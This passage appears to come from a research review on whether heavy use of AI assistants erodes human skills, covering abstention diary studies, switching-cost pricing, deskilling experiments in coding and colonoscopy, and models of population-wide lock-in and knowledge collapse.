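Ten South Koreans who used AI heavily at work or university tried to do without it for four working days. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had them write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use it, and interviewed them afterwards (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*). Some postponed tasks until the study was over. Others accepted lower standards, like the graduate student who decided that her emails to her professor didn't need perfect English. Participants often underestimated how long work would take without AI, and a private English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

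Some of the difficulty came from lost or missing skills. All ten said AI had made it harder for them to develop skills, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. She also didn't much want to learn. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had got AI to solve problems for them were less likely to persist when they later worked alone.

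Other people's use of AI also makes it harder to stop. A professor told one of the Korean students to use AI to get paperwork over with, and several participants felt they would fall behind without it. A person who stops alone still has the deadlines that her colleagues can meet with AI. She also can't bring back services that have closed. If Ruth gave up her assistant, she would have the same long drive to a bank clerk as the man next door.

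These accounts come from a small group whom Oh and colleagues chose partly because they depended on AI. The participants also saw advantages in working without AI, such as understanding their work better and feeling that it was their own. In Zhao and colleagues' much larger experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks didn't work significantly longer hours, though they may have got less done. They had all agreed in advance that $40 a week was enough to make up for the inconvenience.

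Short breaks from AI may give a misleading idea of how hard it would be to stop for good. People can postpone a difficult task during a four-day break, but they couldn't put it off for a year. A year would also give them time to relearn some skills, find colleagues to ask and agree on different deadlines. Experiments in which only individuals stop can't show what would happen if a whole workplace stopped together, because everyone else keeps using AI and the pace of work stays the same.

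One Korean content creator switched between AI services to get another point of view, and preferred this to asking a person. Someone like that can easily leave any one AI company and still find it very hard to stop using AI altogether.

### Why sellers may start cheap

Zou cites two standard economic accounts, by Paul Klemperer (1995) and by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer (2007), of how the costs of switching to another company weaken competition and protect established firms. In the simplest version, companies charge customers low prices at first and higher prices later, when leaving is costly.

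Suppose that two companies each spend $100 a year to serve a customer. After a year with one of them, moving to the other would cost her $60 in time and trouble. In the second year her company can charge up to $160, because a rival that charged only its own costs would still be no cheaper once she counted the trouble of moving. A customer won in the first year therefore brings $60 of profit in the second. Both companies want that profit, so they undercut each other until the first-year price is only $40. In general, if serving a customer costs c, switching costs her s and the interest rate is r, the prices are

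first year: c − s/(1 + r)

second year: c + s

The example leaves out interest, so r is 0. The customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as she would if switching were free. But she gets the full discount only if the companies compete hard for new customers. A customer who doesn't look ahead might think the $40 price will last and sign up for a service that is worth only $70 a year to her. Companies that have to charge everyone the same price must choose between earning more from existing customers with a high price and attracting new ones with a low price.

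In this theory, the switching cost ties a customer to one company. Dependence on AI affects prices differently because it doesn't tie her to any particular company. Suppose moving between assistants costs Ruth only $10, so the price is $90 in the first year and $110 in the second. In the first year she would pay up to $150 to avoid doing without AI. By the second year her skills are rusty and her deadlines are tighter, so she would pay up to $500, but competition still keeps the price at $110. You couldn't tell from her bill, or from how easily she can change provider, that she now depends heavily on AI.

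She would find this out if something affected all the companies at once. If the two companies merged, they could raise the price toward $500. If a shortage of computing power doubled their costs to $200, she would pay $210 in the second year, although she would have refused even $190 in the first.

A company that spends money to make people dependent on AI in general has to share the benefit with its rivals, so it gains more from features that tie customers to itself, such as memory and connections to other software. If customers could take these with them when they switched, the switching cost s would fall, and both the early discount and the later mark-up would shrink.

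AI companies offer a lot for little or nothing, as the theory predicts for the first stage. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) tested people's choices between hypothetical plans based on those that companies already sell: a free plan with an older model, a plan with the latest model and advertisements, and a plan without advertisements for $20 a month. In Zou's survey, only 32% of ChatGPT users had a paid plan, including those whose employer or school provided it. But a company may have other reasons to give its product away. It may want people's data, expect its costs to fall, or think people need to try the product before they know what it is worth to them.

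It is harder to tell whether AI companies later charge captive customers more, because a company can raise the real price without changing the $20. It can add advertisements, tighten limits on use or keep its best model for a more expensive plan. Zou's respondents, choosing between hypothetical plans, valued answers without sponsored content at $6.46 a month, so adding such content would be like raising the price by about that much. Economists would need to track what the same customers pay and receive over several years, and compare it with what new customers pay and receive. If some people had received a temporary discount by chance, the same records could also help to test for habit. If those people still used AI more than others after the discount ended, that would be evidence of state dependence.

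## Does delegation wear away skill, and does the skill come back?

Several randomised experiments have found that people who let AI do a task for them tend to learn less from it. The evidence that AI makes experts lose skills they already had is much weaker, and most of it comes from one disputed study of colonoscopies in Poland. Hardly anyone has measured how fast people regain a skill once they stop using AI. This gap is serious because the results of the models of fading skill depend heavily on that speed.

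Suppose Ruth's assistant is down for a week. On Monday she writes a clumsy email and leaves two others unanswered, but this is a slump, and by Tuesday most of her emails are as good as they ever were without any relearning. All week she can't make sense of a new lab result, because she has always asked the assistant and never learned what the numbers mean. On Friday she still can't manage the really awkward emails, a skill she used to have and has lost.

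Researchers often call all of these deskilling, but each needs different evidence. Testing people minutes after they stop using AI can't show whether they have lost a skill or are in a temporary slump, and a study of beginners can't show that experts forget.

### The first minutes without AI

The best evidence of a slump comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group did 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that gave answers on request, and another group worked alone. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone.

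Part of that gap was probably an artefact, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants could pass this check by copying from the chatbot. In the second experiment, the researchers instead decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took without AI at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, with reading questions, found a larger gap of 76% against 89%, and again people who had used AI skipped more questions.

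Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. The people who worked alone had done more practice, so they may have improved more. But the skipping in two of the experiments suggests that people who had used AI were also less willing to try. The paper proposes that after a chatbot has answered in seconds, working something out feels unusually slow, which makes delegating more attractive the next time. That would be a habit that could grow without any loss of skill. Everyone took the final test immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

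In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who chose to ask for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse afterwards, solving 3.42 per minute compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Those who asked may have done so because they were already struggling.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), citing a later version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, says that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code after Italy's ban cut off their access to ChatGPT. This suggests that ChatGPT had been giving them poor help. It doesn't rule out skill loss, because it can't show whether they would have been even better if they had never used ChatGPT.

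### Skills that people never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a chatbot capable of writing the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check code written by AI.

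Using AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, although everyone with AI finished both tasks and four of the 26 without it did not. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had used the chatbot:

| What they did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
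|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by delegating | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions. Still, the seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took barely longer than those who delegated everything. In the models, *u* should therefore measure how much of the thinking a person hands over. Hours spent with a chatbot are a poor measure of that.

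The quiz came straight after the tasks, so by itself it can't show how long the difference lasts. A trial by André Barcaui (2025) tested undergraduates 45 days after they had studied a topic, and those who had used AI still did worse. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites the trial as evidence of lasting harm, and a temporary slump would surely have passed by then.

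Schoolchildren who practised maths with AI also learned less, but the loss was much smaller when the AI withheld the answers. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam, taken without AI, than students who had practised without it. Another group used a tutoring version of the same model that gave hints instead of answers. Park and colleagues say this removed the loss entirely, while *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* says it only partly mitigated it.

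Using AI can even improve the work people later do without it. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort than people who got feedback from human editors, and later wrote better letters without help. In another experiment, students who came up with their own ideas before consulting a chatbot gained most on a later task without it. The paper also reports that at a large American university, the arrival of ChatGPT had no significant effect on grades in the courses most exposed to it. Kewenig and colleagues warn that journals may be more likely to publish some results than others, so it is too early for an overall verdict on AI and learning.

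### Skills that experts lose

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares procedures that the same 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. This fall of 6 percentage points has a wide margin of error, from 1.6 to 10.5.

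The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from the waiting list and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in total. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates in the autumn had been due to chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned that factors other than AI might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

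The procedures with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If AI helps at all, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The data also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues prefer, which is that the doctors' unaided work got worse, and that this effect has made AI look better in other trials than it is.

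Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, repeat the objection that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly, which would be surprising if skill had really declined. The objection is partly right, because the number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. But the average number of adenomas found per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and this fall only narrowly missed statistical significance.

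Even if the fall was real, it doesn't look much like forgetting through lack of practice. The doctors did 795 colonoscopies without AI in the earlier period and 648 in the later one, and the 648 exclude the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI arrived. The doctors were therefore getting nearly as much unaided practice as before. A change in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused when it is off. In a published letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and attend more to other things. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool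 fails. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating.

A longer study found no such decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the procedures without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving and the others stayed about the same. But the doctors also gained three years' experience, which could have hidden a modest loss.

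*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Ehsan and colleagues (2026) studied cancer specialists whose work became more efficient with AI. According to Kewenig and colleagues, the early gains hid a decline in expert judgement that only later showed up as lost skill. The study suggests how such a loss might go unnoticed, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and inferred a loss of skill from how confident they felt and how often they used AI, but confidence can fall without any loss of skill.

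### Pilots, drivers and calculators

Pilots worked with automation long before office workers did. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Stephen Casner and others (2014), who found that airline pilots' manual flying skills had largely survived years of using autopilot. Their ability to keep track of the aircraft's position, diagnose failures and decide what to do next had weakened. Park and colleagues report that 38% of the pilots failed basic tests of this kind in a simulator. But in their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a study that found manual skill had declined in heavily automated cockpits.

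People who habitually use satellite navigation have worse spatial memory, and in a small study by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) it also declined faster over three years. People with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use navigation, which could explain the worse memory but less easily explains the faster decline. Practice appears to have the opposite effect. The rear hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, is larger in London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets, than in bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. The difference grows with years on the job and doesn't appear in trainees who fail to qualify.

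Calculators are the best counterexample. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators got better at both calculation and problem-solving. They also cite a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology were less likely to develop cognitive impairment. The second finding is weaker evidence because people whose minds are failing may stop using technology.

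A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do both. Margondai and colleagues think generative AI might therefore do more harm than earlier tools, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support. The pilots fit this hypothesis fairly well, because they kept the skill they still used and lost some of the thinking that the autopilot had taken over.

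People who delegate may also gain a new skill, directing AI. Kewenig and colleagues had 297 workers write two short documents with AI. For the first, some workers used an interface that made them specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote anything. This group produced better documents than the others, and also wrote better instructions for the second document, when they no longer had the interface. There was some evidence that they remembered more about the topics three days later. They also rated the AI as less helpful and more tiring to use.

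This is a real gain, but it doesn't protect Ruth from dependence. It would strengthen her taste habit, and she couldn't use her new skill without the assistant.

### Does the skill come back?

A Norwegian trial comes closest to an answer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

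| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before, and of the six experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. The experienced group's figures are roughly compatible with any change between a fall to 23% and a rise to 31%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The phases were many months apart, so it also can't rule out that the less experienced doctors would have improved more without AI.

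Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that any harm may disappear once AI is gone. But nobody tested the Norwegian doctors without AI during the middle phase, so they may have lost some skill and regained it, or they may never have lost any. The experienced ones found no more polyps with AI than without, and if they were largely ignoring it, it probably had little effect on their skill.

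To measure recovery, researchers would need to test experts without AI before they start using it, while they use it regularly, and several times after they stop. If performance returned within a day or two, the problem would have been a slump. If it returned over months, the pace would show how quickly people relearn. No study has tested AI users this way. Park and colleagues treat Bastani's tutoring group as a sign that people who keep practising can recover, but those students had never used the unrestricted version, so they had no loss to recover from.

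*AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, says the remedy for a lost skill is simple in principle: bring back the practice that AI displaced. It also says the loss is easy to see because people do worse on assessments they used to pass, but that is true only if someone still assesses them without AI. Professionals may not notice their own decline, and often play it down when asked, according to *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026). The same paper notes that people keep a skill better if they have overlearned it, meaning that they kept practising after mastering it. A lawyer who drafted contracts for twenty years before she used AI might therefore lose much less skill in a year than one who started drafting them last spring.

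Older research on memory offers some hope that people can regain lost skills. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn lists of forgotten syllables faster than he had first learned them, an effect psychologists call savings. Experts whose skills faded while they used AI would probably get some of the same benefit, but relearning syllables is very different from relearning diagnosis or legal drafting.

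The lack of evidence partly reflects what researchers have chosen to study. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. AI companies' logs record what people do with AI, so they can't show what those people could do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it, but assignments and exams differ in so many other ways that the gap in scores can't be attributed to AI.

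### How fast does skill change?

In Caosun and Aral's model, κ is the speed of both forgetting and relearning, so an expert who delegates everything keeps a fraction e^(−κt) of her skill after t years. Park and colleagues fitted a forgetting rate to several published results. Three of their rates can be converted into yearly values of κ:

| Skill | Decline they assume | κ per year | Time to lose half |
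|---|---|---|---|
| Finding adenomas | 21% in 12 weeks | 1.04 | 8 months |
| Finding one's way | 30% in 3 years | 0.12 | 6 years |
| Pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% in 20 years | 0.024 | 29 years |

These rates are rough guesses. Each comes from a single observation, so the model would have fitted any decline, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They derived the 30% from a correlation, which measures how closely navigation use and memory are related, not how much memory anyone lost. The 38% is the share of pilots who failed a test, which needn't equal the share of skill the average pilot lost. A fourth rate, from Bastani's students, isn't a forgetting rate, because those students had never learned the material.

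The colonoscopy figure also assumes that AI did all the work, but it was on for only about half of the procedures. Correcting for that raises κ to about 2.2. The model then implies that if the Polish doctors had carried on, their unaided detection rate would eventually have settled at about 13%. The three-year study that *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* describes found nothing like this, which is another reason to think that the Polish fall, if real, was mostly due to attention.

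We can see what would follow if skills really did differ this much by changing only κ in the earlier example of a tipping point. In that example, AI on its own produces at most 0.625, a fully skilled person produces 1, and people discount the future at 0.3 a year. With κ at 0.1, someone with half her potential skill was on the borderline between learning and delegating everything.

If κ is 1.04, nobody gets trapped. Even a complete novice learns, because learning unaided gives her a lifetime value of about 2.59, compared with 2.08 if she delegates everything. If κ is 0.12, there is a tipping point at a skill of 0.44. If κ is 0.024, a novice delegates everything and never learns, while an expert delegates about 6% of her work and still has about 94% of her skill after forty years.

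In this model, skills that fade quickly are less worrying because they also come back quickly and people have more reason to maintain them. For skills that fade and return slowly, the outcome depends on what people could do before AI arrived. Experts keep most of their skill, while beginners gain too little from years of practice to make it worthwhile.

Savings would improve matters. Suppose people forget at a rate φ when they delegate and relearn at a rate ρ when they practise:

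change in S = ρ(1 − u)(S̄ − S) − φuS

If ρ and φ both equal κ, this is Caosun and Aral's equation, and someone who delegates half her work ends up with half her potential skill. If she relearns three times as fast as she forgets, she ends up with three quarters of her potential skill. She would also start to delegate sooner, because she could regain lost skill faster. Tripling ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 halves the value of α at which she starts, from 0.5 to 0.25, if skill is worth as much in delegated work as in unaided work, σ and φ are both 0.1, and S̄ is 1.

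Park and colleagues assume the opposite, that relearning gets harder as skill falls, much as in Battu's model. This makes the loss of skill nearly irreversible. They present that result as a prediction, but it follows from how they wrote the equation, and they have no data on anyone regaining skill.

The experiments on learning and these rough values of κ suggest that beginners have more to lose from delegating than experts do. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) makes a similar argument about careers. It cites payroll records showing that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 16% relative to other workers since generative AI became widely available, while older workers in the same occupations have kept their jobs. The records measure employment rather than skill, and other causes may have contributed to the fall, but savings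 in relearning cannot help people who were never hired to do the work.

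## How could many separate choices tip a whole population?

A whole population can come to depend on AI even if each person chooses sensibly. People copy colleagues who seem to be doing well, they rely on knowledge that others produce, and newcomers who never had a skill eventually replace the people who did. Several models from 2026 show how these effects can create a tipping point. In one of them, a period of unusually cheap or useful AI leaves almost everyone dependent on it, even after that period ends. Nobody has fitted these models to records of how people use AI, so they show what could happen but not how likely it is.

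### Why good choices can add up to a bad result

Caosun and Aral find that a worker who plans ahead is never worse off for having AI. This result doesn't extend to a town of such workers, because they affect one another. If Ruth stops writing her own awkward emails, she can take her own loss into account, but she has no reason to consider the loss to the new clerk who would have asked her how to word one.

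Newcomers matter even more. In the earlier example of a skill that fades very slowly, experts kept nearly all of it throughout their careers, while novices never learned it. Suppose a profession consists of such experts, with equal numbers at every stage of a forty-year career. Over the next ten years, a quarter of them retire and novices replace them. After forty years, nobody can do the work unaided, although hardly anyone lost the skill. Yearly tests of the same experts would show almost no decline.

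People also look at how well AI works for a colleague or classmate before they try it. Copying saves them the trouble of finding out for themselves, but what works for an experienced colleague may not work for them.

### A population of imitators

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a large group of workers who all do the same kind of task, either alone or with AI. Their payoffs are

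working alone: s

working with AI: b − cx

Here s is a worker's unaided skill, from 0 to 1, b is the benefit of AI-assisted work, and x is the share of workers who use AI. The parameter c measures how much AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. For now we set c to 0, which leaves out this loss. Skill changes as in Caosun and Aral's model, with λ as the speed of both learning and forgetting, except that at any moment a worker does either all of her work with AI or none of it.

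Every so often a worker reconsiders. She looks at a random colleague and, if that colleague works the other way, copies her with probability

½ + 0.4 × (colleague's payoff − her own payoff)

An AI user who earns 0.6 and sees an expert earning 1 will therefore copy the expert 66% of the time. But the user then earns only what her own faded skill allows, which may be 0.2. People in this model don't look ahead or consider whether a colleague's success depends on experience they lack.

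If we measure time by the average interval between these decisions, AI use in a large group changes according to

change in x = 0.8x(1 − x)(b − m)

where m is the average skill of the people who are working without AI at that moment. AI use spreads when b is higher than m and shrinks when it is lower. The skill of the AI users doesn't appear in the equation, because nobody can see it in their work.

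### Why it is harder to go back

Suppose everyone is an expert and one person tries AI. Her colleagues all earn 1, so AI spreads only if her payoff from using it, b, is above 1. An AI that does 95% as well as an expert does not spread.

Now suppose everyone uses AI and has lost their skill. One person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, starts working alone. She earns almost nothing at first, so she is likely to give up, but her skill grows for as long as she keeps going. Anyone who copies her also starts with almost no skill. The population goes back to unaided work only if each holdout wins over more than one colleague, on average, before she returns to AI. That number is

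[1 + 0.8(s̄ − b)] / [1 + 0.8(b − s̄)]

where s̄ is her skill averaged over the time she holds out. It exceeds 1 only if s̄ is greater than b.

With λ at Lambiotte's default of 0.2, the borderline is at b = 0.32. If b is 0.25, a holdout's average skill is about 0.34, and she wins over 1.16 colleagues. If b is 0.5, she gives up sooner, her average skill is only 0.28, and she wins over 0.7 colleagues.

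So whenever b is between 0.32 and 1, a population of experts stays expert and a population of AI users stays dependent. At b = 0.4 the dependent population produces less than half of what it would produce if everyone could go back together. If skill never faded, people would take up AI when b rose above 1 and drop it when b fell below 1. In this model, skill loss only makes it harder to stop using AI, and doesn't make experts more willing to start.

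The borderline for going back depends only on how fast people relearn, because a holdout has already lost all the skill she could lose. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the borderline from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting affects how many AI users it takes to tip a population whose skills have had time to adjust. With b at 0.6, the tipping point is 71% of workers using AI if they forget half as fast as they relearn, 59% if the two speeds are equal, and 48% if they forget twice as fast.

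This makes the missing evidence on relearning more important. If workers reconsider once a week, a λ of 0.2 means that their skills adjust in about five weeks, which is very fast. If they instead relearned at a rate of 1.04 a year, the rate at which doctors forget how to find adenomas under Park and colleagues' assumptions, the borderline would fall to about 0.04. Hardly anyone who gave up AI would then go without it long enough to become worth copying. That rate of forgetting is itself a rough guess, but it shows that Lambiotte's 0.32 could greatly overstate people's chances of going back.

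As in Caosun and Aral's model, the trap is weaker if skill also helps people work with AI. Lambiotte tested this in a version with some loss of distinctiveness and some random experimenting, where both outcomes are stable over a range of b 0.24 wide. The range narrows to 0.14 if each unit of a user's own skill adds 0.2 to her AI-assisted work, and to 0.05 if each unit adds 0.4.

### Who still has the skill?

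Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up at opposite extremes. Take 1,000 workers, of whom 700 use AI, and let b be 0.6. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 are fully skilled and the rest have no skill at all. If the skilled include all 300 people who work without AI, the whole population goes back to unaided work. If they include only 180 of those 300, with the other 420 among the AI users, everyone ends up using AI. (These outcomes follow from a line that Lambiotte fitted to the results of simulations.)

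People judge working without AI by those who already do it, and 120 unskilled people in that group make it look like a bad choice. Skilled AI users also help the population return to working without AI, because some of them go back and bring their skill with them, but that skill fades while they still use AI. In this example, a unit of skill helps the population return about three times as much when someone who works without AI holds it as when an AI user does.

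In Lambiotte's simulations with 70% of workers starting on AI, the initial average skill correctly predicted the outcome in about 86% of runs. Tracking average skill separately for AI users and those working alone, along with the spread of skill among those working alone, raised this to about 97%. A national survey that reported only average skill and the number of AI users would therefore miss important information about how skill is distributed.

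### When a temporary advantage has lasting effects

So far people have changed only by copying others, so a population of experts would never take up AI, however good it became, because there would be no AI user to copy. Lambiotte adds a 2% chance, each time a worker reconsiders, that she picks one of the two ways of working at random. Both outcomes are then stable only for b between 0.48 and 0.82. If b rises slowly from a low level, few people use AI until b passes 0.82, and then almost everyone does. If b then falls slowly, most people keep using AI until b drops below about 0.45.

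Lambiotte also tested a temporary advantage by starting a population of experts with b at 0.6, raising b to 1.2 for a while, and then returning it to 0.6. The increase could represent a period of low prices, which sellers have their own reasons to offer. When it lasted 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed dependent afterwards. At 16 units, 30% did, and at 17 units, all of them did. This is the same kind of hysteresis that followed Ruth's broken wrist, but in a whole population.

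To lock a population in, the advantage has to last long enough for AI use to spread from a few experimenters to most people, and for the new users to lose enough skill that going back is unattractive. If the chance of experimenting is 0.5% instead of 2%, the advantage has to last about 24 units. If people forget a quarter as fast, it has to last about 37, and if they forget four times as fast, about 11.

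If workers reconsider every week, 16 time units is about four months. That figure assumes that skills adjust within weeks, so it isn't a forecast. If skills adjusted at 1.04 a year and people reconsidered only about every ten weeks, the same 16 units would last about three years. "Locked in" means only that most people were still using AI 400 units later, which is nearly eight years at one decision a week. Because a few people always experiment, any finite population would eventually leave the locked-in state by chance.

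### When everyone's work looks alike

AI-assisted work may lose value as it spreads. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that access to generative AI improved short stories but made them more alike, and publishers value a story less when it resembles many others. Once everyone uses AI, its users gain b − c, so the value of b below which a dependent population goes back to working alone rises from 0.32 to 0.32 + c. If c is 0.3, that threshold is 0.62. If c is above 0.68, there is no lock-in. In that case, for some values of b, the population settles into a stable mixture of AI users and people who work alone, because each way of working brings more benefit when fewer people choose it.

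Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues published a very similar model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), a month before Lambiotte, who had developed the same ideas independently. They trace c to the overlap between people's outputs. Each piece of work falls into one of many categories and loses value if a competitor's work falls into the same one. If AI produces a narrower range of work than people do, c is high and AI users reduce the value of one another's work.

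An AI that produces more varied work is better for its users and for readers, but it removes one limit on dependence. In one of Frigerio and colleagues' examples, more varied output lowers c from 0.25 to 0.10. The level of b at which experts take up AI falls only slightly, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the level at which AI users go back to working without it falls from 0.79 to 0.65. The comparison holds everything else fixed, so it isn't an argument for making AI output less varied.

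Frigerio and colleagues also show that lock-in and inequality pull in different directions. What matters is ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people change their way of working. If AI use can wipe out a person's skill completely, two stable outcomes are possible only if

1/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

where m now stands for the rate of random switching. In the same populations, people who work alone are more skilled than AI users by ρ/(1 + ρ).

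When ρ is small, people switch back and forth too often for their skills to adjust, so everyone has about the same skill and the population easily gets locked into using AI. When ρ is large, people keep to one way of working for years. Those who work without AI stay highly skilled whatever the others do, so AI use is less likely to take over, but the population divides into experts and people with almost no skill. With c at 0.25 and m at 0.002, lock-in becomes impossible once ρ passes about 2.8, and by then the skill gap between the two groups is nearly three quarters of the scale. Both kinds of population have an average skill of 0.6 when 40% of people use AI.

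### Knowledge that nobody is paid to share

In these models of imitation, people influence one another mainly by example. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who also need one another's knowledge. To make a good decision, they need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, in order to use what they know about the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms.

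Effort produces both knowledge about the particular case and general knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug does it to fix her own system, but she also learns something that would help other engineers if she wrote it up. The benefit to them is an externality. In this model, AI gives advice about the particular case. That advice replaces the effort she would have made to fix her own system, so her contribution to general knowledge is lost too.

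In the simplest version, with a convenient cost of effort, a person's payoff is

G(X) × G(Y) − ½e²

Here e is her effort, X is the precision of general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what she knows about her own case. G converts a precision into the chance of being close enough to the truth. Her effort and AI advice both add to Y. Everyone's combined effort adds to X, but X shrinks as the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date.

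Better advice raises Y without effort, so people try less hard. General knowledge then declines, which makes studying one's own case less worthwhile, so people try even less hard. An example with invented numbers shows where this leads in the long run. In it, people start with a precision of 0.5 about their own case, effort e by everyone adds 10e to X, and change in the world adds 0.2 to the variance of general knowledge each period.

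| Precision of AI advice | Chance of getting the general part right | Chance of getting the particular case right | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

In this model, moderately accurate advice is best for people, and very accurate advice leaves them worse off than no AI, though they wouldn't notice this at first. When advice with a precision of 6 arrives, people still have the general knowledge that earlier effort built up, and their payoff jumps from 0.52 to 0.88. It then falls with each generation, to 0.44. Each generation does the best it can with what it inherited, and would be worse off if it alone gave up the advice.

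Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, long-run welfare eventually falls as advice becomes more accurate. Whether society can get stuck with no general knowledge depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Let ε be the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. When general knowledge is nearly gone, maintaining it at X takes effort in proportion to X², while people choose effort in proportion to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, people then make too little effort to maintain what remains. Knowledge therefore collapses if it starts below a tipping point, which rises as AI advice gets more accurate. Beyond a critical accuracy, it collapses from any starting level.

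An ε of 4 is a very strong response, since it means that a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate ε. The invented numbers above use an ε of 1, so people in that example could rebuild their general knowledge if they got less accurate advice. The irreversible collapse therefore depends on a much stronger assumption than the long-run loss of welfare does.

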